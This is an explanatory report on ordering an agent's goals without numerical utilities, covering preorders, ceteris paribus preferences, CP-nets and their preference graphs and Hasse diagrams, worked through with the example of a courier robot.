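# Ordering an agent's goals without numbers: default orderings, conditional preorders and CP-nets

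## Preferences as orderings: what a preorder says and leaves unsaid

A preference ordering records which of two results is at least as good as the other for an agent, but not by how much. The agent can be a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Economists and decision theorists usually also give every result a number, its utility, so that choosing well means finding the result with the highest number. When such numbers aren't available, as is often the case, a designer can use a default ordering of the agent's goals, plus conditional orderings that replace it in stated circumstances. Much of this technique comes from work on conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, a standard notation in computer science for preferences that depend on circumstances.

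A courier robot in an office building has three goals: the parcel is delivered (D), the corridor stays quiet (Q), and the robot is back at its charger (R). Delivery is always better than no delivery, and quiet is always better than noise. The robot should be at its charger once the parcel has arrived, but anywhere else until then, because it can't deliver the parcel while parked. Saying that the robot "prefers" one result to another means only that its designers want it to choose the first when both are possible.

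The basic relation is "at least as good as", written ≽. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the usual definitions of the other comparisons in terms of ≽. A is strictly better than B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. A and B are indifferent, or tied, when both hold, and incomparable when neither does.

A preorder is any relation of this sort that is reflexive (every item is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C). These conditions permit ties and pairs with no comparison at all. Adding completeness requires that, for every pair, at least one item is at least as good as the other. Adding antisymmetry rules out ties between different items. Suppose the courier has a fourth goal, a clean floor, and its designers rank the four by how much each matters.

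| Kind of ordering | Ties? | Gaps? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preorder | allowed | allowed | Delivery above the other three; quiet and return tied; clean floor unranked against those two |
| Total preorder | allowed | none | Delivery, then quiet and return tied, then clean floor |
| Partial order | none | allowed | Delivery above the other three; quiet above return; clean floor unranked against those two |
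| Total order | none | none | Delivery, quiet, return, clean floor |

The names vary from author to author. A preorder is also a "quasi-order", and a total preorder is also a "weak ordering".

Completeness is a strong requirement and often an unnecessary one. Someone who must pick one of five objects and knows which she likes best has no reason to rank the other four. Comparisons can also be missing for different reasons. The designers may have a settled view about the clean floor that they have not yet worked out, so there is one right way to fill the gap. They may have no view, and several ways of filling it would do equally well. Or the two things may be incomparable, as when someone cannot say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A preorder represents all three cases the same way, as a missing comparison.

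### Telling a tie from a gap

Ties and gaps are easy to confuse because in both cases neither item is strictly better. The philosopher Sören Halldén built two early logics of preference in 1957. In the one he called Theory B, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), "equally good" means that neither item is better, so every gap counts as a tie.

The small-improvement test distinguishes incomparability from indifference. In Flanigan and Halstead's (2018) example, neither St Paul's Cathedral nor the Eiffel Tower seems more impressive than the other. If they were equally impressive, a tiny improvement to St Paul's would make it the more impressive of the two. It does not seem to, so they are not equally impressive.

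Transitivity lets us test whether A and B are incomparable by slightly improving each in turn. Suppose A ≽ B, whether the two are tied or A is strictly better, and let A+ be a slightly improved A, so that A+ ≻ A. Then A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ also held, A ≽ B would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A. So A+ is strictly better than B. It follows that if A+ is not strictly better than B, then A is not at least as good as B. Likewise, if a slightly improved B+ is not strictly better than A, then B is not at least as good as A. When both conditions hold, A and B are incomparable.

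In the courier example, the designers say that neither A (a noisy delivery) nor B (a quiet corridor with no delivery) is better. They are then asked to compare B with a noisy delivery that arrives ten seconds sooner, and A with an undelivered parcel and a slightly quieter corridor. If they answer "neither" both times, A and B are not tied, because a small improvement to either would have broken a tie. A program that stores a tie would therefore misrepresent their preferences. If they prefer the quicker delivery to B, the original pair may have been tied, or it may have been incomparable and the ten seconds were enough to settle it.

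Philosophers dispute how much the test proves. Espinoza (2008) argues in *The small improvement argument* that the test cannot distinguish real incomparability from vagueness in words such as "better" and "equally good". Raleigh (2023) objects in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* that it counts against completeness only for someone who already has a reason to keep transitivity instead. That objection matters a good deal to whether a rational agent may have gaps in its preferences, but less to someone building a preorder, which is transitive by definition. The worry about vagueness is harder to set aside, because a designer who hesitates may well have an unclear preference rather than a missing one, and a preorder has no separate way to represent an unclear preference.

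Transitivity also limits what a designer may enter as a tie. The classic example is a row of a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, but if the designer enters every neighbouring pair as a tie, transitivity makes the first cup tie with the last, which is wrong for anyone who dislikes sweet coffee. Leaving neighbours incomparable avoids this problem, because incomparability need not be transitive.

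### What numbers add

Items that tie with one another form a class. By transitivity, if one member of a class is preferred to an outside item, every member is, so the classes can be ordered. *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) describes how the classes of a total preorder form a single strictly descending sequence. In the table's total preorder, delivery comes first, then quiet and return tied, then clean floor. Items can be grouped the same way when a preorder has gaps, but some classes remain unranked against others.

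A single descending sequence is easy to number. Give delivery 3, quiet and return 2 each, and clean floor 1. This is an ordinal utility function: one item gets a higher number than another exactly when it is strictly better. The numbers 100, 7, 7 and 0 would do just as well, and so would any others in the same order. For a finite set, every total preorder has such a function. (Some complete orderings of infinite sets have none, as Gérard Debreu showed in 1954.)

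No single numerical function can exactly represent an ordering with gaps, because numbers are completely ordered. Whatever number the clean floor gets will be above, below or equal to the number for quiet, which adds a comparison that the designers never made. A function can still give A a higher number than B whenever A is strictly better, but a higher number then doesn't imply that A is better. On a finite set, the ordering can be recovered from all the functions that follow this rule and give tied items equal numbers, because they agree about the pairs that the preorder ranks and disagree about the pairs it leaves open.

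Cardinal utility carries more information than an order. Most work on it aims at an interval scale, on which differences between numbers are meaningful, as they are between temperatures in degrees Celsius. Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani (2014), in *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence*, note that this requires a further kind of judgement, that the step from one item to another is at least as large as the step between two others. The usual way to obtain such judgements is to ask about gambles, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

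The courier robot shows why choosing between gambles takes more than an ordering. If the robot ends up at its charger whatever happens, a quiet delivery is best, a noisy delivery is next, and a noisy failure is worst. Utilities of 10, 8 and 0 fit this order, and so do 10, 2 and 0. Suppose the robot must choose between a certain noisy delivery and a risky route with an even chance of the best and the worst result. The risky route has an expected utility of 5 under both assignments, so the certain delivery is better under the first, where it has a utility of 8, and worse under the second, where it has a utility of 2. Both assignments give the same ordering, so the ordering alone doesn't determine which option is better.

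### Ordering goals and ordering outcomes

"Delivery matters more than quiet" compares two goals, which can both be achieved. "A noisy delivery is better than a quiet failure" compares two outcomes. An outcome specifies whether each goal is achieved, so only one outcome can occur.

A bare comparison of goals is ambiguous. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences, someone prefers having a dog to having a cat. She may mean that she prefers a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog. She may also mean that if she already has a cat, she would like a dog as well, or that if she already has a dog, she does not want to add a cat. Halldén adopted the first meaning as a rule, so that preferring p to q means preferring p without q to q without p. Applied to the courier, the rule turns "delivery over quiet" into "noisy delivery over quiet failure". *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle,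 Shoham and Wellman, 1991) describes the same situation from the agent's side. The agent would like both p and q, but if it can have only one, it takes p.

An ordering of the goals does not by itself determine an ordering of the outcomes. Suppose delivery matters most, then quiet, then return. This ranking doesn't determine whether delivery alone is better than quiet and return together. Someone has to add a rule for combining the goals.

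The designers could rank the outcomes directly if there were only a few yes/no goals. Three goals give 8 outcomes and 28 pairs to compare, which would take an afternoon at most. But n goals give 2ⁿ outcomes, so ten goals give 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs, and twenty give more than a million outcomes and about 550 billion pairs. Doyle and Wellman treat the full ordering as an ideal that no planning system can hope to encode directly. The designers therefore need statements that each cover many pairs.

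### All else being equal

"Delivery is better than no delivery" needs careful interpretation, because its strongest reading ranks every outcome with a delivery above every outcome without one. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, test that reading on a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Since the monkey might get the bananas only after a long delay, slip on a peel along the way, or win the state lottery ten years later, many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without.

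The strong reading causes more trouble when there are two goals. If every outcome with a delivery is at least as good as every outcome without one, then a noisy delivery is at least as good as a quiet failure. If every quiet outcome is also at least as good as every noisy one, then the quiet failure is at least as good as the noisy delivery. The two outcomes therefore tie, and the designers can no longer say that delivery matters more. Doyle and colleagues proved that, however many independent goals there are, the strong reading allows at most three grades of outcome: all goals achieved, some achieved, and none achieved.

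The remedy is to compare only outcomes that are alike in every other respect. A preference limited to such comparisons is called *ceteris paribus*, or "all else being equal". Wellman and Doyle call a condition a goal if, for every setting of the other variables, having it is at least as good as lacking it. For the courier, "delivery is better" now stands for four comparisons, one for each combination of quiet or noisy with returned or away, and "quiet is better" stands for another four. Neither statement ranks the noisy delivery against the quiet failure, because those outcomes differ in two respects, so the designers can rank them either way or not at all.

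Logicians had reached this idea decades earlier. In *The logic of preference reconsidered*, von Wright (1972) credits Halldén's 1957 book as the pioneer work and his own *The Logic of Preference* (1963) as its successor. The 1963 book contains a rule called amplification, which requires a preference for p over q to hold both when any unrelated condition r is true and when r is false. In *Everything Else Being Equal*, van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2008) explain that this rule keeps a preference for a raincoat over an umbrella from being upset by comparing a raincoat without boots to an umbrella with boots. They distinguish this from "all else being normal", a reading that tolerates exceptions. By 1972 von Wright was calling such preferences "holistic" and had observed that they do not form a linear order, a fact he thought people had missed, causing much of the confusion in the subject.

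Work on planning agents around 1990 seems to have reached the same idea from a different starting point. Planning programs of the time treated a goal as a condition that a plan either met or missed, so they had no basis for choosing between two plans that both succeeded, and no guidance when every plan failed. Wellman and Doyle wanted to ground goals in decision theory, and they tied their definition to preferential independence, a concept from the theory of utilities with several attributes. Their 1991 paper does not cite von Wright, but they acknowledged the similarity in 1994. They added that he had not addressed how to specify what the "all else" consists of, and that his logic therefore supported only the simplest inferences.

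Neither "at the charger" nor "away from the charger" fits the definition of a goal, because a goal must be better for every way of fixing the rest, and being at the charger is better after a delivery but worse before one. Wellman and Doyle discussed the same problem with a raincoat, which is worth wearing in the rain but a nuisance otherwise, and they suggested several solutions. One is to build the condition into the goal, which for the courier would give "at the charger if and only if the parcel is delivered". Another is to look for a more basic goal, such as staying dry in the raincoat example. Designers can also keep the variable as it is and state the preference conditionally: all else being equal, being at the charger is better given a delivery, and being away is better given no delivery. A CP-net consists of statements of this conditional form.

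## Writing conditional preferences as a CP-net

A CP-net is a graph of variables in which each variable has a small table of conditional preferences. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues proposed CP-nets in *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (1999) for people, such as customers choosing a product, who can rank simple alternatives but lack the patience, or sometimes the ability, to supply utilities. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) gives a fuller account, with the main definitions and proofs.

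### Building the net

The designers first list the variables that matter to them. For each variable, they then ask which of the others can change their preference over its values. These are the variable's parents, and the designers draw an arrow from each parent to the variable, its child. Finally, they give each variable a table with one row for every combination of its parents' values. In each row, they rank the variable's own values, all else being equal.

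The courier's designers always prefer delivery and quiet, so D and Q have no parents. Their preference about R depends only on D.

| Variable | Parents | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | none | always | delivered ≻ not delivered |
| Q | none | always | quiet ≻ noisy |
| R | D | parcel delivered | at charger ≻ away |
| R | D | parcel not delivered | away ≻ at charger |

The designers wrote four rows instead of comparing 28 pairs of outcomes. A variable with k yes/no parents needs 2ᵏ rows, so the number of rows stays small as long as no variable has many parents. In one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, someone dressing for the evening prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white one if they don't. The shirt's two parents are the jacket and the trousers, so it needs four rows. Ten yes/no variables with at most two parents each need no more than 40 rows,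 while comparing their outcomes directly would involve more than half a million pairs.

A CP-net over variables X₁, …, Xₙ consists of a directed graph whose nodes are those variables and a table for each variable. The table for Xᵢ gives a total order of the values of Xᵢ for every assignment of values to the parents of Xᵢ. Variables can have more than two values.

Arrows in a CP-net show how preferences depend on circumstances, while arrows in a causal diagram show what affects what. The arrow from D to R means that delivery changes where the designers want the robot to be, though delivery need not make the robot go anywhere. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes a rule for deriving facts about utility from causal graphs, and contrasts it with earlier directed graphs, whose arrows record whatever dependencies an agent's preferences happen to have. The two kinds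 of arrow can point in opposite directions. A headache pill acts on the headache, so the causal arrow runs from the pill to the headache, but the CP-net arrow runs from the headache to the pill because whether someone wants to take the pill depends on whether they have a headache.

### What the missing arrows assert

Leaving out an arrow is a substantial claim about the designers' preferences. The concept behind it is preferential independence. Let x₁ and x₂ be any two assignments of values to a set of variables X, and let y₁ and y₂ be any two assignments to all the other variables. X is preferentially independent of the others if

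x₁y₁ ≽ x₂y₁ exactly when x₁y₂ ≽ x₂y₂.

A variable X is independent of the other variables if the ranking of its values stays the same however the others are fixed. If the other variables are divided into two groups, Y and Z, then X is conditionally independent of Y given Z when, for all values x₁, x₂ of X and all assignments y₁, y₂ to Y and z to Z, x₁y₁z ≽ x₂y₁z exactly when x₁y₂z ≽ x₂y₂z. Anyone who draws a CP-net asserts that each variable is conditionally independent of the remaining variables given its parents.

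The courier's net has no arrow from Q to R, so the designers' preference about where the robot is must not depend on noise. If they wanted a noisy robot back at its charger even with the parcel undelivered, they would have to add that arrow, and R's table would grow to four rows.

Unlike independence in probability, preferential independence can hold in only one direction. Brafman and Domshlak's *Preference Handling* gives the example of a buyer who always prefers a cheap car to an expensive one of the same brand, but prefers a Toyota among cheap cars and a BMW among expensive ones. The buyer's preference over price is independent of brand, but the preference over brand depends on price. Likewise, D is independent of R, but R depends on D.

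### From tables to comparisons

There are two ways to define which comparisons between outcomes follow from the tables. One uses complete orderings of the outcomes. Suppose a row applies when a variable's parents have the values u, and it ranks x above x′. An ordering satisfies the row if it places uxy strictly above ux′y for every assignment y to the remaining variables. An ordering satisfies the net if it satisfies every row of every table, and a net is satisfiable if at least one ordering satisfies it. The net entails that o is better than o′ if o is above o′ in every ordering that satisfies the net.

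The other definition uses improving flips, each of which changes one variable to a value that its table ranks higher, given the current values of its parents. One outcome is better than another if a chain of improving flips leads from the second to the first. For the courier, improving flips of D, Q and R in turn change 000 (undelivered, noisy, away) to 100, then 110, then 111, so 111 ≻ 000.

Boutilier and colleagues proved that the two definitions agree for every net without cycles. One half of the proof follows from transitivity. Each improving flip is a comparison that some row requires, so it holds in every satisfying ordering. Because orderings are transitive, every satisfying ordering also ranks the end of a chain of flips above its start.

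For the other half, suppose that no chain of improving flips leads from o to o′. Take all the comparisons that single flips produce, and add o ≻ o′. Adding it can't create a cycle, because that would require a chain of improving flips from o to o′. One can therefore extend these comparisons to a complete ordering. This ordering places o above o′, and it satisfies every row because it respects every flip. So the net doesn't entail that o′ is better than o.

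The agreement matters in practice because nobody could go through all the orderings of even a modest number of outcomes. A chain of flips is a short proof that a person or a program can check one step at a time. (Finding a chain can be much harder than checking one.)

### The courier's order

Leave Q aside for a moment and put a blank in its place, so that 1_0 means delivered and away. The first row for R gives 1_1 ≻ 1_0. The row for D, with the robot away in both outcomes, gives 1_0 ≻ 0_0. The second row for R gives 0_0 ≻ 0_1. Together they put all four combinations in order:

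1_1 ≻ 1_0 ≻ 0_0 ≻ 0_1

It is best for the robot to deliver and return, next best to deliver and stay out, then to fail and stay out, and worst to fail and sit at the charger.

Since no arrow connects Q to the other variables, the same sequence holds once for the quiet outcomes and once for the noisy ones:

- quiet: 111 ≻ 110 ≻ 010 ≻ 011
- noisy: 101 ≻ 100 ≻ 000 ≻ 001

Each quiet outcome is also better than the noisy one in the same position, by a single flip of Q. The best outcome is 111 and the worst is 001, where all three variables have the wrong value.

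These comparisons settle 22 of the 28 pairs. Each sequence ranks six pairs. The other 16 pairs set a quiet outcome against a noisy one, and ten of them follow from a flip of Q combined with steps along a sequence. The remaining six are incomparable:

101/110, 101/010, 101/011, 100/010, 100/011, 000/011.

In both 101, the noisy delivery, and 010, the quiet failure, the robot is where it should be. The tables don't rank these two outcomes. A chain of improving flips from 010 up to 101 would have to turn quiet into noise, and a chain in the other direction would have to undo the delivery, but neither change is ever an improving flip. Designers who think a delivery is worth some noise have to add an explicit priority, which a plain CP-net can't express.

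Fourteen strict total orders of the eight outcomes satisfy the courier's net. They agree on the 22 pairs and differ on the six.

### Why a net without cycles always has an ordering

Contradictory rows would make a CP-net useless, but Boutilier and colleagues proved that the rows can't contradict one another if the arrows contain no cycle, whatever the designers write in the tables. Their proof removes one variable at a time to build an ordering that satisfies every row.

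Because the graph is finite and has no cycles, at least one variable has no parents. The designers can pick such a variable and sort the outcomes into blocks by its value, from best to worst. Within a block the value is fixed, so they can delete the variable and keep only the rows of its children's tables that fit that value. This leaves a smaller net without cycles for each block. They repeat the step within each block until only one variable remains, whose table is already an ordering.

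The result satisfies the removed variable's table because every outcome with a better value is in a higher block. It satisfies the other tables because their rows compare only outcomes in the same block.

For the courier, starting with D puts the four deliveries above the four failures. Taking Q next and R last gives

111 ≻ 110 ≻ 101 ≻ 100 ≻ 010 ≻ 011 ≻ 000 ≻ 001.

But Q has no parents either, and starting with it gives

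111 ≻ 110 ≻ 010 ≻ 011 ≻ 101 ≻ 100 ≻ 000 ≻ 001.

Both orderings satisfy all four rows. The noisy delivery (101) is above the quiet failure (010) in the first and below it in the second, so the tables don't determine the order of that pair.

### Cycles and ties

Two variables are enough for a contradiction if each is a parent of the other. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, give an example that fits the courier's variables D and R. Keep R's table as it is, but let the preference about D depend on R: if the robot is at its charger, no delivery is better, and if it is away, delivery is better. Starting from delivered and returned, the improving flips now run

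1_1 → 0_1 → 0_0 → 1_0 → 1_1.

Every outcome is better than itself, and no ordering satisfies the net, although each table makes sense on its own. The two definitions of "better" also give different results here. When no ordering satisfies a net, every comparison holds vacuously in all satisfying orderings, including the claim that noise is better than quiet, but no sequence of flips turns quiet into noise. Goldsmith and colleagues define "better" by flips, and call a net consistent if no chain of flips returns to its starting point.

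Some nets with cycles are consistent. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers meat to fish if the wine is red and fish to meat if it is white, and who also prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish. Meat with red and fish with white are both undominated, and the tables don't rank them against each other. No net without cycles can represent these preferences, because such a net always has a single best outcome.

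How often people need cycles is disputed. Boutilier and colleagues reported that in many domains they had trouble inventing cyclic nets that seemed reasonable, since all the variables in a cycle have to be equally important. They also gave a real example, web page layout, where the best way to show one item depends on how its neighbours appear, and vice versa. Checking an arbitrary cyclic net for consistency is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. A designer can often avoid the cycle by merging its variables into one, such as "meal", with four values to rank, but merging k yes/no variables produces 2ᵏ values.

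Ties can cause a contradiction even without a cycle of arrows. Suppose the designers didn't care whether the parcel arrived, but kept the two rows for R. Then 1_1 ≻ 1_0, 1_0 ties with 0_0, 0_0 ≻ 0_1, and 0_1 ties with 1_1, so 1_1 is preferred to itself. Boutilier and colleagues give a rule that prevents this. If two values of a parent are tied, each child's table must rank the child's values the same way under both. Someone who wants two things to match but has no preference about either alone can use one merged variable or a consistent cycle.

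An empty preference table differs from a tie. In *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020) imagine a town whose rules allow people to have a cat or not, and don't mention bobcats. They enter a tie for cats and leave the table for bobcats blank, which makes every outcome with a bobcat incomparable to every outcome without one. The standard definition requires a complete table for each variable, so leaving one blank requires an extended form of CP-net.

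### Finding the best outcome

Comparing two given outcomes may take a long search, but finding the best outcome of a net without cycles is easy. A procedure that Boutilier and colleagues call a forward sweep visits each variable after its parents and gives it the value that its table ranks highest for the parents' chosen values. Its running time is proportional to the number of variables. For the courier, it sets D to delivered, Q to quiet and then R to "at charger", which gives 111.

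The sweep works the same way when circumstances fix some of the values. If the recipient's office is locked, D is fixed at "not delivered". The sweep skips D, sets Q to "quiet", and uses the second row for R to set R to "away". The result is 010, the best outcome without a delivery. If the charger is out of order, R is fixed at "away" and the sweep gives 110.

The answer is right because the sweep's result is better than every other outcome with the same fixed values. From any of those outcomes, the sweep reaches the same result by going through the variables one at a time, and each step either leaves the outcome unchanged or makes an improving flip. This argument doesn't cover restrictions that link variables, such as "the robot can't both deliver and stay quiet". These can leave several undominated outcomes, and choosing among them requires comparisons.

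Boutilier and colleagues illustrate the sweep with software that displays medical records. A physician writes a net for six parts of a record, including scans, a graph and notes. With nothing fixed, the sweep hides the CT image and shows the newer X-ray with its segments marked. When a reader zooms in on the upper right of the CT image, the program treats that choice as fixed and sweeps again, so the physician did not have to plan for that click. The X-ray now appears unmarked, with a summary of the physician's notes beside it.

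### Why parents outrank their children

The courier's net ranks 1_0 above 0_0. In 1_0 the parcel has arrived but the robot hasn't returned, which breaks the preference about R. In 0_0 the robot is rightly still out, but the parcel hasn't arrived, which breaks the preference about D. Breaking the parent's preference therefore counts as worse than breaking the child's, even though the designers never explicitly stated that delivery matters more than return. Boutilier and colleagues remarked in 1999 that this was surprising.

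This is because "all else being equal" holds the values of the other variables fixed, even when a flip changes which of those values are preferred. The row for D compares a delivery with no delivery while the robot stays away in both cases. "Away" is the right value for R before the delivery and the wrong one after it. The flip of D still counts as an improvement, so the gain on D must outweigh the loss on R. If a parent has several children, one flip can make all their values wrong and still be an improvement, so the parent's preference then outweighs those of all its children together.

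The priority is less dependable further down the graph. In another example from the 2004 paper, a diner prefers meat to fish as a main course. With meat the diner prefers fish soup, and with fish, vegetable soup. Fish soup calls for white wine and vegetable soup for red. The net doesn't rank meat, vegetable soup and white wine against fish, vegetable soup and red wine. The first dinner breaks the preferences about soup and wine, while the second breaks only the one about the main course, which is the parent of soup and the grandparent of wine. Ben Amor, Dubois and colleagues (2016), in *Graphical models for preference representation*, call the implicit priority debatable and add that it isn't transitive. A CP-net can't always rank breaking the preferences of a child and a grandchild against breaking those of two children, though one might expect the first to be less bad.

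Whether a modeller wants this priority depends on the case. The courier's designers probably do, since a delivery with no return is still a delivery. It also suits rules that state what to do after a breach. In Calegari and colleagues' town, dogs are forbidden, a house with a dog must have a fence, and a house without one must not. The resulting order is

no dog, no fence ≻ no dog, fence ≻ dog, fence ≻ dog, no fence.

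A fence makes an illegal dog less bad, but the house is still worse than one with no dog. Contracts with penalties for late delivery are similar, since a supplier who pays the penalty has still broken the original promise.

In other cases the result is plainly wrong. Suppose an office manager slightly prefers the window open, and wants the burglar alarm off when the window is open and on when it is shut. Written as a net with the window as parent, these preferences rank an open window with the alarm on above a shut window with the alarm on, even though the open window would make the alarm ring all night. The mistake is in the window's table, because the manager's preference for an open window depends on the state of the alarm. Before drawing an arrow, a designer can look for such mistakes by checking whether the preference between the parent's values would hold with the child fixed at each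 of its values.

Adding a statement that the alarm matters more than the window wouldn't repair the net. As Ben Amor and colleagues point out, giving a child variable priority over its parent contradicts comparisons the tables already produce, which makes the net inconsistent. The manager can instead merge the two variables into one with four values, and rank those values so that the ones with the alarm ringing come last.

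Another remedy is to change how the tables produce comparisons. In *Expressivity of Possibilistic Preference Networks with Constraints*, Ben Amor, Dubois and colleagues (2017) call the priority "a feature not deliberately required" and study a network that doesn't impose it. Each broken preference multiplies an outcome's score by an unknown weight between 0 and 1, and one outcome is better than another only if its score is higher whatever the weights are. For the courier, let d be the weight for a missing delivery, r for staying out after a delivery, and s for being at the charger without a delivery. The scores are 1 for 1_1, r for 1_0, d for 0_0 and d × s for 0_1. The network still ranks 1_1 first and 0_0 above 0_1, but doesn't rank 1_0 against 0_0, because r could be larger or smaller than d.

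Designers who want the priority can add the condition that d is less than r to restore the whole order of the CP-net on D and R. Without that condition, they lose part of the original statement about delivery, because the network no longer ranks a delivered parcel above an undelivered one when the robot will stay out regardless.

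## Drawing the preferences as graphs

A CP-net has two directed graphs, which are easy to confuse. The dependency graph has a node for each variable, and the preference graph has a node for each outcome.

| | Dependency graph | Preference graph |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | variables | outcomes |
| An arrow from X to Y means | the preference over Y depends on the value of X | X is better than Y, and they differ in one variable |
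| Size for the courier | 3 nodes, 1 arrow | 8 nodes, 12 arrows |
| Useful for finding | how many rows each table needs, and in what order a forward sweep visits the variables | the best and worst outcomes, and the pairs that the tables leave unranked |

The arrow from D to R in the courier's dependency graph doesn't mean that delivery is better than return. If the designers reversed every preference in their tables, the arrow would stay where it is.

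The preference graph contains more information. Laing (2020) notes in *Conditional Preference Networks* that it is equivalent to the CP-net, so a reader can recover the dependencies from it. All four arrows for D run from a delivery to a failure, whatever the other values are. The arrows for R run from "at charger" to "away" among the deliveries and in the opposite direction among the failures, so D must be a parent of R. If the designers had also drawn an arrow from Q to R but written the same preferences for quiet and noisy, the preference graph would not change. Laing calls such an arrow degenerate, and the designers could delete it.

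Published figures use different conventions, which can mislead readers. Boutilier and colleagues draw the arrows of the preference graph from worse to better, in the direction of an improving flip, and put the worst outcome at the top, whereas this report draws them from better to worse and puts the best outcome at the top. Some papers also add a second type of arrow to the dependency graph to show priority. In *CRISNER*, Santhanam, Basu and Honavar (2015) use a dotted red arrow from A to B to mean that A matters more than B.

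### From a cube to a Hasse diagram

The courier's preference graph is a cube with one outcome at each of its eight corners and one dimension for each variable. Each edge joins two outcomes that differ in a single variable, and the tables determine which way its arrow points.

| Variable | Arrows, from better to worse |
|---|---|
| D | 111 → 011, 110 → 010, 101 → 001, 100 → 000 |
| Q | 111 → 101, 110 → 100, 011 → 001, 010 → 000 |
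| R | 111 → 110, 101 → 100, 010 → 011, 000 → 001 |

*The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) describes the full order as the transitive closure of this graph, which means that a path of arrows ranks the pair at its ends, just as a single arrow does. The twelve arrows rank twelve pairs directly, and longer paths rank ten more.

A Hasse diagram leaves out every arrow that a longer path already implies. Two of the courier's arrows are redundant in this way:

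- 111 → 011 follows from 111 → 110 → 010 → 011.
- 101 → 001 follows from 101 → 100 → 000 → 001.

In both cases the longer path changes R, then D, then changes R back. This is possible only because the preferred value of R depends on D. If the three variables were independent, all twelve arrows would be needed. More generally, when every variable has two values, a redundant arrow always indicates some dependency, because the longer path has to change a variable and later change it back.

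Ten arrows remain. By convention, a Hasse diagram uses lines instead of arrows, with the better outcome at the upper end of each line.

```
quiet   noisy

 111
  |   \
 110     101
  |   \   |
 010     100
  |   \   |
 011     000
      \   |
         001
```

The drawing is a ladder with sloping rungs. The quiet outcomes are in the left column and the noisy ones in the right, both in the order 1_1, 1_0, 0_0, 0_1. The noisy column starts one row lower, and each rung joins a quiet outcome to the noisy outcome that is otherwise the same. Adding lines from 111 to 011 and from 101 to 001 turns the ladder back into the cube.

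### Reading the diagram

The best outcome, 111, has no line going up from it, and the worst, 001, has no line going down. A diagram can have several outcomes with nothing above them. Each is undominated, but none is better than all the rest.

One outcome is better than another if a path leads downward all the way from the first to the second. For example, 110 is better than 000 because downward paths connect them through 010 and through 100, even though no single line does. A path that goes down and then up doesn't count. The path from 110 down to 100 and up to 101 shows only that 110 and 101 are both better than 100. If no downward path exists in either direction, the two outcomes are incomparable.

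Counting the outcomes below each node helps check a drawing. For the courier, there are 7 below 111, 5 below 110, 3 each below 101 and 010, 2 below 100, and 1 each below 011 and 000. These add up to 22, the number of pairs the tables rank.

The diagram also gives every complete ordering that fits the tables. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012) describes these orderings as the topological sorts of the preference graph, which are lists of all the outcomes arranged so that every arrow points from an earlier item to a later one. The courier's designers can build such a list by repeatedly choosing an outcome that has no unlisted outcome above it. After 111, they can choose either 110 or 101, and choices like this lead to the 14 orderings counted earlier.

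### Height is not value

In the drawing, 101 is two rows above 011, but the tables don't rank these outcomes. The gap comes from choosing to start the noisy column in the second row. If that column started in the fifth row instead, below the whole quiet column, every line would still run downward, but 011 would be above 101.

The number of steps between two outcomes doesn't measure value either. Getting from 111 to 011 takes three steps in the Hasse diagram and one on the cube, although the preference between them is the same in both.

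Turning positions into numbers can go wrong, as an attempt by Stuart Armstrong (2019) shows. *Toy model piece #1* tries to build a utility function from a person's "partial preferences", which are simple comparisons such as "the more people smile, the better the world is". Armstrong models each partial preference as a preorder over possible worlds. The smiling preorder compares two worlds only if they differ in nothing but the number of people smiling, so its graph is a set of separate chains, one for each way the rest of the world could be. The courier's preference for quiet has the same form when drawn alone, with four separate arrows.

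Armstrong gives each world a utility according to its place in its chain, in steps of 2 and with an average of 0. The worlds in a chain of four get −3, −1, 1 and 3, and those in a chain of three get −2, 0 and 2. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that these numbers depend on how finely someone divides up the worlds. Suppose the lowest world of the shorter chain has two near-copies, each differing by the position of a single atom and each very slightly worse. Adding them makes a chain of five, and its top world now gets 4 instead of 2. That is higher than the 3 given to the top world of the other chain, though neither world has changed. Armstrong replied that such weak preferences belong in a separate partial preference with a low weight.

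Another reader imagined one chain of worlds in which everyone's basic needs are met and another of worlds in extreme poverty. Both chains would have an average utility of 0. Armstrong responded by adding a preference that ranks extreme poverty as worse. Both of his replies are reasonable, but each adds a judgement that was not in the original chains.

Branching preorders needed a more complicated procedure, which chooses the utilities that minimise the sum of squared differences along the lines of the Hasse diagram. Six weeks later, in *Toy model piece #4* (2019), Armstrong gave up general preorders because they allowed too many kinds of structure. His replacement starts from a one-to-one map between worlds, such as "the same world with one person fewer", so its graph contains only chains and cycles. The courier's diagram would not fit because two lines lead down from 111, so the designers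 would have to split it into several partial preferences.

### Merging cycles

Both of Armstrong's versions allow cycles. His example is the belief that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. Because the coast is a loop, this belief implies that every city is at least as nice as every other. No drawing can place every city below the next one clockwise, so Armstrong merges the cities into a single point.

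The same procedure works for any preorder:

1. Draw an arrow for each statement that one item is at least as good as another. A tie gets an arrow in each direction.
2. Find the strongly connected components. These are the largest groups in which a path leads from every member to every other member. An item that is on no cycle forms a group by itself.
3. Replace each group with a single node.
4. Draw an arrow from one merged node to another if any arrow led from a member of the first group to a member of the second.
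5. Remove the arrows that longer paths imply, and draw the rest as a Hasse diagram.

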